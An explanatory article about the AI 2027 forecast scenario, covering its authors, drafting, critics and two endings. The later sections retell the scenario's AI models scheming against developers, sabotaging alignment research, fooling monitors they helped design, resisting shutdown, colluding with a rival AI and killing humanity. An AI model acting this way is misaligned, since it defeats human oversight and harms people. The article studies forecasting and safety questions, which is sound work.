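# Scott Alexander and the AI 2027 scenario: how it was written, criticised, defended and revised

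## The people, the 2021 forecast and the basic ideas

AI 2027 is a scenario, published as a website on 3 April 2025, that describes month by month how artificial intelligence might overtake people at nearly all intellectual work by the end of 2027. The United States and China race each other in the scenario, which has two endings. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, made the forecast. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following, rewrote it as a story and then helped to defend it.

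Alexander is a psychiatrist who publishes under his first and middle names. He made his reputation with Slate Star Codex, a blog he started in 2013, where he wrote long essays on psychiatry, statistics, politics and how to read a scientific paper. Much of its audience came from the rationalist community, a loose network centred on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members care about clear reasoning and worried about advanced AI well before most people did. He took the blog down in June 2020 because the New York Times planned to print his full name. In January 2021 he opened its successor, Astral Codex Ten, on Substack, where he regularly writes about forecasting and AI. In his post *Introducing AI 2027*, he called himself a part-time volunteer on the project and credited the forecast to Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

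### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo studied philosophy before he turned to AI. On 6 August 2021 he posted *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year future history, on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. His method was to write a history of 2022, assume it had happened, write 2023 on top of it, and repeat. He argued that most stories start from an ending and work backwards, whereas real events unfold forwards and aren't arranged to prove a point. He also thought that discussion of AI's future was too abstract, and that writing out one concrete case can show its author that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed.

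A detailed story is nearly certain to go wrong somewhere, even when every step is the best guess available. If each of five steps has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 8%. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo expected the world to "diverge quickly" from his account, and he challenged anyone who later held that against him to produce their own trajectory from 2021.

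In the story, hype about chatbots builds through 2022 and 2023. The biggest models of 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn the money back within a year or so. In 2024 companies stop making models much bigger, the chip shortage eases, and AI-written propaganda spreads. By 2025 interest has moved to what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", in which a model writes notes to itself, or several copies of it divide a task and review each other's work, before answering. In 2026 AI assistants arrive and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. AI has not yet affected economic growth, and the internet has split along ideological lines.

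Much of this happened. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* credits the 2021 post with four correct predictions: chain-of-thought (a model writes out its reasoning before it answers), inference scaling (using more computation when a model answers, to get better answers), sweeping American export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. None of these was obvious in 2021, when language models mostly continued whatever text a user gave them. Alexander puts the post "two years before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT came out a little under sixteen months later, in November 2022.

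Alexander lists three misses in Kokotajlo's forecast. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024. AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022 rather than 2025. The rise Kokotajlo predicted in AI-generated propaganda "failed to materialize".

Kokotajlo said that his Diplomacy prediction was wrong about the mechanism as well as the date when Collier (2026) went through the post with him for the magazine Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had imagined developers training language models on games until they became good agents, but they actually trained them on mathematics, coding and web-research problems. He also conceded that he had overestimated how fast the industry could build new chip factories and hadn't thought about the cost of AI that plays video games with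 its user. He agreed that he was probably wrong about propaganda too, but kept wide error bars on how large its effect has been because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

Jonny Spicer, who is not part of the team, scored the post in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025). He took 35 predictions from the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and gave each one 2 if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. He also rated how hard each had been to foresee.

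| Chapter | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |

Spicer's own bottom row has 8 and 6 in the middle columns because of an addition mistake. He gives an average score of 1.43 out of 2, but his table works out to about 1.34. He compares this with the 0.82 that an earlier review gave Isaac Asimov, though he admits the comparison is unfair because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. The share of clear hits falls from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024. Spicer thought the technical predictions did better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

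Spicer's scoring is weak evidence. He spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. It also isn't fully independent, because he changed several marks after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague on AI 2027. Nobody seems to have scored the chapters for 2025 and 2026 in the same way. Collier's interview is a friendly review in which Kokotajlo helps to assess his own predictions. There is also a selection effect, because people return to a forecast from 2021 when it turned out well and few bother to score the ones that failed.

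Still, the post is much better than most people would have managed, which explains why AI 2027 got a hearing. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much this record should move a sceptic, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead, which makes its task easier, but it depends on more changes. The 2021 post had to foresee a handful, from models that predict text to chatbots, then to written-out reasoning, then to agents that act on a computer. AI 2027 also needs wholly new kinds of model and AI that takes over AI research, so the earlier post's good record is only modest evidence that the new forecast is right.

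### From OpenAI to the AI Futures Project

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 to work on governance, and he wrote internal reports there on how the race to build human-level AI might unfold. He did not publish the promised sequel to his 2021 post. Alexander says this was because the job limited what Kokotajlo could say in public. In an introduction that a user named Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo wrote that he had meant to continue past 2026 but "chickened out".

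He resigned in 2024 because he believed the company was acting recklessly, according to Kevin Roose's New York Times column, which The Star ran as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage OpenAI. This could have cost him about $2 million in shares, though he later confirmed that he had kept them. In June 2024 he and other former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without fear of reprisal. He then founded the AI Futures Project, and work on the scenario began that summer.

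Four others worked with him on AI 2027 besides Alexander, and AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives their backgrounds:

- Eli Lifland forecasts AI capabilities and, at publication, ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting competition.
- Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
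- Romeo Dean, who covers chip production, was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard.
- Jonas Vollmer ran operations and communications, and helped to manage Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's staff list no longer included Vollmer. The project's money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Larsen led its next big scenario, a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The team already thought AI was dangerous before it wrote AI 2027. Roose notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about AI, and that in 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

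### The ideas behind the forecast

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Roose rightly calls the term fuzzy. One forecaster may require AI to beat experts in every profession and another may require it only to match an ordinary office worker, so their dates can differ by years even if they agree about the technology. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

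AI 2027 gets from one to the other quickly through an intelligence explosion. AI research is itself cognitive work, so once AI can do a large part of it, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The scenario measures this speedup with an R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the team takes to be about half of AI progress, and not the other half, growth in computing power. It accounts for the time that experiments take to run.

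A multiplier is a relative speed, and it doesn't remove limits on progress. Suppose that ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would hit physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs would hit them after 18 to 37 days, and the cost would stop falling. So the argument for an explosion depends on how much room for improvement is left when it starts, and on whether AI that writes excellent code also becomes good at the rest of research. Roose isn't convinced that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills that the story requires.

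The best-known measure of how close AI is to this is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs an AI on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. This length is the AI's 50% time horizon. A 50% horizon of one hour means that the AI completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the AI may need only minutes. Because an AI that fails half the time is of little use to an employer, METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

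When AI 2027 came out, METR had found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Alexander listed a post on that result in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures blogging and AMA*, with the question of whether the true pace might be faster. An AI that starts at one hour needs about 7.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, which takes a little over four years at seven months per doubling and two and a half years at four months.

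The fear in the scenario is misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it. A company can write down the rules and values it wants and train a model towards them, but it can't inspect the finished network to see what the model has learned. It can only watch how the model behaves. For example, a model that gets good ratings for honest answers may have learned a general commitment to honesty, or only a habit of being honest when raters can check. The two look identical in testing and differ only when nobody can check, which could be most of the time with an AI more capable than its overseers. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good goals than it looks, though this doesn't establish that trained models will have bad ones.

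The last idea is statistical, and it caused more confusion about AI 2027 than any of the others. A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen spreads probability over many years. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here is an invented forecast for AGI:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in this year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of this year |
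|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% |
| 2029 | 10% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |

The other 49% is spread thinly over the years after 2030, with some of it on "never". The forecast's mode is 2027, because no other year has as much as 18%. Its median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50% there. This gap is typical of forecasts about a new technology, which can't arrive earlier than today but could be delayed by decades. The long tail of later dates makes the median later without moving the mode.

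Someone with these beliefs could honestly write a story set in 2027 and also say that AGI will probably come later. That was roughly Kokotajlo's position at publication, though his two dates were closer together. According to Astral Codex Ten, his median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, while 2027 remained his most likely year. Alexander and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast outcome, meaning there was about a one in five chance of things going that fast or faster.

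## How the scenario was drafted and what Alexander wrote

Eli Lifland wrote the first version of AI 2027 in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with a little help from Kokotajlo. He described this in August 2026 on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Alexander says the project started in the summer of 2024, about when Thomas Larsen joined. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the draft that became the published text dated from December 2024. These dates are compatible because the team threw away complete drafts along the way.

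They worked as Kokotajlo had in 2021, writing one period at a time, each building on the last, until the story reached an ending. Then they scrapped the text and started again. AI Futures Project describes one restart on the scenario's website, but says in the PDF edition that this happened "many times".

Restarting makes sense for a story built this way, because a change in an early year affects all the later ones. Real events also overtook the drafts. Kokotajlo remembers an early one in which SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, became law, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The team avoided predicting the 2024 presidential election by publishing after it. For the 2028 election, they asked congressional staffers and think-tank researchers in Washington, found that nobody knew, and chose Vice President Vance. Kokotajlo told Sun that people shouldn't read much into the choice.

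When the drafting reached the wilder parts of 2027, the team stopped to run war games. In each, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out events after April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Kokotajlo's favourite discovery was a reliable lie detector, which players in one game asked their AIs to invent. It made a treaty between the United States and China easier to enforce, since each side could test the other's leaders every day. The president then used it to check the loyalty of his own people, and the game went through a coup and a countercoup. The team considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but decided to write their own version and borrow ideas from the games.

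The published counts of exercises and readers don't agree. The scenario's main page lists about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people. On its About page, AI Futures Project gives "more than a dozen" exercises, over 30 runs of the exercise, and hundreds of reviewers. Kokotajlo says that more than 100 people commented on the draft the team sent round at the end of December 2024. The About page thanks about 80 people by name, and some of them became critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about large language models. Marcus mentions in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that he read only a small piece in draft, so a name on the list doesn't mean that the person read the whole scenario or agreed with it.

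Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the plot. He, Lifland and Larsen worked on all of the content, but towards the end Lifland concentrated on the timelines and takeoff forecasts and Larsen did much of the drafting. Romeo Dean, working part-time, wrote the compute and security forecasts and helped with the passages that use them. Jonas Vollmer gave feedback and helped to run the exercises. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, built the website. Kokotajlo estimates that the project took five people working full-time for more than half a year, compared with about two months of half-time work on his 2021 post. Lifland counts only three full-time people, so the total is probably somewhat lower.

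### Alexander's share

Everyone involved agrees that Alexander rewrote the text and did not make the forecast. They describe the size of his contribution quite differently.

Alexander's own account of his role is the most modest. He joined in October 2024 to do "some writing and publicity work", and in Astral Codex Ten he declined credit for the forecast and most of the writing. The website credits the other four with writing the content and Alexander with rewriting it "in an engaging style", and adds that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". The PDF lists him second of five authors, after Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander put in substantially less time than anyone else, Dean included, but was "probably a very large contributor to the success". Lifland also said Alexander rewrote a few entire drafts, including the final one.

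These accounts are consistent if "writing" covers two jobs. Four people decided what happens and drafted the text, which took most of the hours. Alexander then went over all of it several times, so he had probably worked on most of the sentences that the public read. At least one critic of the forecast has introduced AI 2027 as a short story by Alexander, which is roughly right about the prose, but he did not devise the plot.

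It's much harder to tell which sentences Alexander wrote. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admired the drama of the line "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work" and guessed in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that Alexander wrote it. But Harms was an outsider, and nobody can check his guess without the earlier drafts.

Kokotajlo maintains that the rewriting changed the story's style but not its events. That is probably true of the main events, but a change of style can also add a claim. In January 2027 of the story, the leading company decides not to release its new model. The sentence puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks, so a reader concludes that the company is using safety as a cover for keeping the model to itself. A company might plausibly behave this way, but an ordinary forecasting report would have had to argue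 for it. The scenario only implies it, through quotation marks that may or may not be Alexander's.

### How the story and the forecasts fed each other

The website includes research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. By Lifland's account, the team did not simply build these first and then write a story to match.

The compute forecast came first. The team finished much of it early and put its results into the scenario, and later adjustments were easy because small changes in the number of chips don't alter the plot. The work on AI goals also came before the passages that depend on it. The team didn't know what a misaligned AI would want, so they listed hypotheses, which grew into the supplement, and used the one they thought most likely in the story. In that version, the AIs come to value things that help with almost any goal, such as knowledge and influence,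 for their own sake. Lifland remembers putting the chance of that outcome at perhaps 10% or 20%.

The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, after the story already had its date. 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the drafting began. As Lifland recalls the reasoning, AI was already very good at most things apart from long tasks with many steps, and companies mainly needed to train it to do those. When Kokotajlo's median slipped by a year, the story stayed in 2027, partly because, as Alexander put it, "it would be annoying to change". Lifland also said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow, would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The takeoff forecast did affect the spacing between milestones, from automated coding to automated research to superintelligence. Otherwise the two supplements mainly explained what the team already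 thought.

An error in the timelines model doesn't refute the 2027 date by itself, since the date didn't come from the model. The model also gives the date less support than it seems to, because people who already had 2027 in mind chose how to build it. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own estimates, which is a partial check. The model did test the date to some extent, since a result of 2045 would presumably have made the team reconsider.

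### Choosing events one at a time

Lifland used an example to describe a flaw in repeatedly writing the most likely next step. Suppose something extreme has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include an extreme event, yet the chance of at least one in 24 months is about 52% (1 − 0.97^24).

The arithmetic also shows why the method is tempting. The chance of exactly one such event in the two years is about 36%, and of two or more about 16%, so a story with no such event is the most likely of the three, even though it's more likely than not to be wrong. The 36% is also spread over 24 months and many kinds of event, so any particular story with a shock in it is far less likely than the story without one.

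The dramatic events in AI 2027, such as Chinese spies stealing a model and a whistleblower leaking a memo to the New York Times, all result from the AI race. No stock-market crash or war over Taiwan interrupts the main story. Harms called the result "unrealistically smooth" and compared it to the planning fallacy, in which people estimate how long a project will take by imagining each step going normally. He added that leaving out surprises makes events in the scenario come too early, because a war or strict regulation could slow things down more than a hardware breakthrough could speed them up. He also predicted that people would look back and call the scenario too fast because some unlikely event had happened, and he wished the team had warned of this more prominently.

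The team mostly agreed. In April 2025 it replied to an alternative scenario in which a crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote or co-wrote the post on the team's blog that contained the reply. AI Futures Project argued that if each of three shocks has a 30% chance, each is unlikely enough to leave out, though at least one will probably happen. If the shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66%, and the chance of all three, as in the alternative scenario, is under 3%.

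One solution is to sample shocks at random. A writer could roll a hundred-sided die for each month and add a shock whenever it lands on 1, 2 or 3. The story would then have about the right number of shocks, though the choice of which ones would be arbitrary. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more shocks, but he recognizes that critics would pick on whatever strange event the story contained, and they'd be right that this exact event was improbable.

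### What the narrative form does in two passages

The chapter for late 2025 introduces OpenBrain, a fictional company that is building the world's largest datacentres. A parenthesis explains that the name is there "to avoid singling out any one existing company", and that the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind. AI 2027 therefore assumes that one company will have a clear lead, which is disputed.

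Harms objected to the scenario giving one company a clear lead. He thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and would stay so, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and spies are at work. A close race would also change the plot, since much of the story depends on how much pressure competitors exert. The team replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of a few months becomes a large lead in ability. A company doing research at ten times the normal speed for three months would make two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The reply is reasonable for 2027, but it doesn't support a clear lead in late 2025, before any explosion has started.

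The same passage measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It says GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP and OpenBrain's new datacentres will allow 10^28, "a thousand times more than GPT-4", but the ratio of those figures is 500. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but many readers can miss errors like this when a story gives exact-looking numbers.

The second passage comes from March 2027. OpenBrain's AIs have made two research breakthroughs, and the new system, Agent-3, is a superhuman coder. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed, and makes algorithmic progress four times as fast as it would without AI. The models in the story run from Agent-0 to Agent-5. In a note to an earlier chapter, the team says it expects a real company to release models more often, and that it left out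 the smaller releases to save space. The numbering makes a gradual process look like a series of separate steps and leads readers to expect a big jump with each new number.

Marcus complains that the story never explains how anyone builds these systems, and that Agent-2 just arrives "by magic". This isn't quite fair. One of the two breakthroughs is neuralese, in which a model passes its internal vectors back to itself instead of writing its thoughts in words, and the website has a long expandable box on how this would work and why it might be worthwhile by April 2027. The box gives little evidence for that date. Readers who don't open it learn only that OpenBrain has adopted neuralese, and miss two caveats. As far as the team knew, no leading company had yet put neuralese into its best models. The team also writes that if AI still reasons in readable English when it automates research, misalignment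 will be much easier to notice and the whole story becomes "more optimistic".

On the website, a panel of figures sits beside the text and changes as the reader scrolls. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project recommended the site over a plain copy partly because of this "sliding dashboard". A chart in the main text gives similar figures for the end of 2026, when OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year and AI worldwide draws 38 gigawatts. Those numbers extend existing trends. The team warns in another box that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. The panel still gives single figures for 2027, which look as reliable as those for 2026.

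### Does the story make an unlikely future feel likely?

Marcus thinks AI 2027 persuades more through narrative technique than through forecasting. He compares it with the Linda problem, an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described an outspoken woman named Linda who had cared about social justice as a student, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail made the description more convincing but less probable. A month-by-month history of the future adds this kind of detail in nearly every sentence.

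He then argues that the whole chain is improbable, because if the story needs eight separate things to happen and each has a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. This result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he presents as generous but doesn't derive. At 50% each the answer is 0.4%, and at 80% each it is 17%. He also assumes for simplicity that the steps are independent, but an AI that already speeds up research would make the later breakthroughs more likely. He says both that a missed step moves the timeline back and that it makes the scenario fall apart, which are very different results. If neuralese arrives in 2029 instead of 2027, the story could still happen, but later.

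He has a better case when he complains that the team gives no probability for each major step. Some numbers exist elsewhere. Lifland gave a 10% or 20% chance that the AIs would have the goals described in the story, which already makes the literal story unlikely, though other misaligned goals could lead to much the same ending. Alexander's one in five was the chance of things going this fast or faster, whatever else happened on the way. A reader could easily apply that figure, or a higher one, to the whole plot.

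Kokotajlo accepted much of this when Sun asked him about the illusion of certainty. He said the probability of literally this scenario is "extremely small", though he still expects broad similarities between the story and what happens. As in 2021, he distinguishes forecasting from fiction by its aim of guessing correctly. This is a good answer to the charge that they made up a plot to frighten people, but it doesn't answer Marcus's point about readers, because a sincere guess can mislead just as well if it is told vividly enough. The team wanted the story to be vivid. Lifland said a scenario makes the subject feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument does, and Alexander's rewriting served that purpose.

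Whether that is a fault depends partly on what readers believed beforehand. Someone who had never taken the possibility seriously may need a concrete story to do so, and may end up closer to the truth, while a reader already inclined to believe it may become too confident. Neither Marcus nor the team measured this. *Rise of the futurists* (2020), from the think tank Brookings, warns that people are more likely to anchor on a first estimate when they plan from a single scenario.

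The main argument for writing the story anyway is that the writers learn from it. The lie detector came out of a game, and no trend line would have suggested it. In an earlier, unpublished scenario, Kokotajlo had noticed that companies that fall behind in an intelligence explosion gain a reason to call for safety rules. The team later applied the method to policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for handling AGI fail once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Dated stories also help people disagree usefully, since two forecasters can compare theirs and find the month where they diverge. These benefits don't require a dramatic style or a large audience, though the team did want a large audience to get people arguing.

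Marcus argues that stories of imminent AGI work as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic and strengthen the hawks in Washington and Beijing, which speeds up the race that the team wants to slow. Kokotajlo told Sun that this worry keeps him up at night a bit. He expects companies to cite the scenario to investors and as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he argues that they would find some other justification without AI 2027, and that the public can't steer away from a danger it hasn't heard of. This defence assumes that the scenario affects the companies little and everyone else a lot. That could be true, since the companies had thought about AGI for years and most of the public hadn't, but he offers no evidence for it.

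He would counter the illusion of certainty with more scenarios, enough to form a tree of possible futures. The team ran a contest for scenarios by other people and received about 15 entries, most of which he thought were poor. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes the more conventional approach of setting out five futures so that policymakers can test their plans against each. AI 2027 has two endings, but they share every event up to the autumn of 2027, so they offer no alternative to a reader who doubts the first two and a half years.

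## The two endings and why there are two

AI 2027 tells a single story until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using an AI that may be working against it. If the committee votes to continue, nearly everyone on Earth is dead by mid-2030. If it votes to slow down, people in 2030 are rich and mostly content, but a very small group controls them. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, so two members switching sides would lead to the other ending.

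### The story up to the vote

In AI 2027, the AI agents of mid-2025 are clumsy and expensive. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, and by early 2026 its research is moving 1.5 times as fast as it would without them. In mid-2026 China's leaders start pooling their best researchers under one company, DeepCent, and build a guarded datacentre at a nuclear power station. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

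In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, in February 2027. They use an insider's login to reach about 25 servers, copy about 4% of the weights from each, and finish in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. By late summer DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and whenever someone at OpenBrain proposes a pause, someone else points to that gap.

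OpenBrain's models meanwhile go wrong in ways that are hard to see. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, apart from a tendency to flatter. Agent-3 is honest only about things that its training could check. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the small part that rewarded honesty worked only on subjects where the answers were easy to check. Agent-4 comes to want to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and stay in operation. It cares about human wishes roughly as much as people care about those of insects, and it schemes to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

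The safety team finds two signs that Agent-4 may be misaligned. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which would make sense if the model had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes, which are detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour, also keep signalling that the model is thinking about deception and takeover. Neither sign is conclusive, because probes give false alarms and AI experiments often produce odd results. The team has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that its methods wouldn't reliably catch or fix scheming. It asks the company to shelve Agent-4, and the leadership hesitates.

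In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times. The government responds to the outcry by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee has to weigh a danger it can't confirm against the certain loss of a two-month lead.

### The race ending

The committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the model's written rules and retrains it a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 is still misaligned and becomes more careful.

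Agent-4 now faces the problem its makers failed to solve, how to build a more capable AI that shares its builder's goals. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, but its drives conflict, and it isn't sure which of them it would endorse on reflection. It postpones the question by giving Agent-5 one purpose, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

By November Agent-4 understands its own network well enough to rewrite much of it as long but readable code, and the result is Agent-5. OpenBrain uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor the new model, but Agents 2 and 3 are too weak to follow what it does, Agent-4 is on its side, and Agent-5 itself has designed much of the monitoring system. Agent-5 then gains power by giving officials better advice than anybody else can and making sure that reassuring evidence reaches the committee. AI 2027 argues that the plot would work even if Agent-5 lobbied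 no better than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, since the committee already wants to believe that everything is fine.

China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. The president turns it down because America is winning. AI 2027 puts humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, a cheerful month of rapid growth and good new apps.

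In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public and the economy booms. Only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, realises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals but agree to help each other against people. Each tells its own country's generals that the other side is building terrible weapons, so both countries put AI in charge of their armies and of special economic zones full of new factories. By the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month.

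The two governments make peace in 2029 and agree to replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, whose official purpose is to help both countries flourish. Neither side needs to trust the other. Each country gradually swaps its chips for new ones that run only Consensus-1. If one side cheats when 30% of its chips have been replaced, it has to fight that 30% as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. But the two old AIs designed Consensus-1, and it serves their goals. It waits until it is almost certain to win, because it loses very little by waiting and could lose everything in a failed attempt. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, it spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities and sets them off with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store copies.

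### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the committee first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. The half a million copies now have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can read. The copies have to invent new lies to protect the old ones, and the safety team uses these lies to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times the expertise it had before.

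The enlarged team isolates frozen copies of Agent-4 from previous weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, a story they could easily settle on without communicating, but their answers to follow-up questions contain contradictions. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability, which means reading what happens inside a network, and has hidden the solution so that it could use it on Agent-5. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

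Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. The team also rewords its thoughts automatically so that it can't hide coded messages in its wording. Safer-1 is a much weaker researcher, with a progress multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. It is still misaligned because its training rewards the wrong things, but people can read its plans. The researchers try a series of training methods and check each new model's thoughts against the company's rules. In January 2028 this produces Safer-2, which is readable and aligned.

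OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent by slowing down. The president makes up for this with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He shuts down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned too, but it can't risk stopping, so it adopts a quick fix that doesn't work.

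OpenBrain's models don't reason in English for long. Safer-3, which arrives in February, has an advanced design similar to Agent-4's. People can't follow its thoughts, but Safer-2 can, and after that each model checks the next. Safer-4 is superintelligent by April 2028. The human researchers know they will no longer be able to detect a mistake, and some beg for more time. They don't get it because DeepCent is close behind, but Safer-4 happens to be aligned.

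In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 bargains with it, gets most of the resources in space for the Americans who control it, and reports the deal truthfully to the White House. China's leaders think they are signing a peace treaty. Around 2030, protesters and drones overthrow the Chinese government without bloodshed, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is controlled by Washington.

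| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| How the leading AI reasons after the vote | Neuralese | English, until early 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Treaty between the United States and China | 2029, between two misaligned AIs | July 2028, between an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one |
| Who has control in 2030 | Consensus-1 | The Oversight Committee, or whoever took over from it |
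| Humanity in 2030 | Almost everyone dies | Rich, and starting to settle the solar system |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. The endings also look so similar from outside that an ordinary citizen in 2029 couldn't tell which one she was in. Both include an arms race, robot factories in special zones, a treaty and a new AI called Consensus-1. A sentence about 2028, describing government AIs that manage the change so skilfully that people are happy to lose their jobs, appears in both with only the AI's name changed.

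Even the good ending leaves open whether democracy survives. The committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its members agree to let each other read their conversations with the AI, so that nobody can get superhuman help with a private plot. They also release a public version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. In the scenario's PDF edition, AI Futures Project argues that this arrangement can't last. Voters would eventually realise how much power the committee had, and it would have to hand that power to an institution such as Congress or use its AI to end democracy. The authors find both outcomes plausible and don't choose between them, though they think the members would have settled the matter among themselves in 2028.

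### Why neuralese matters so much

Neuralese carries far more information than written language. A model that reasons in text passes on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, which is roughly the size of one number inside the network. A neuralese vector holds several thousand of these numbers, so a model that feeds its vectors back to itself could pass on over 1,000 times as much at each step. Researchers can read the text, but they would have to decode the vectors or trust the model's translation.

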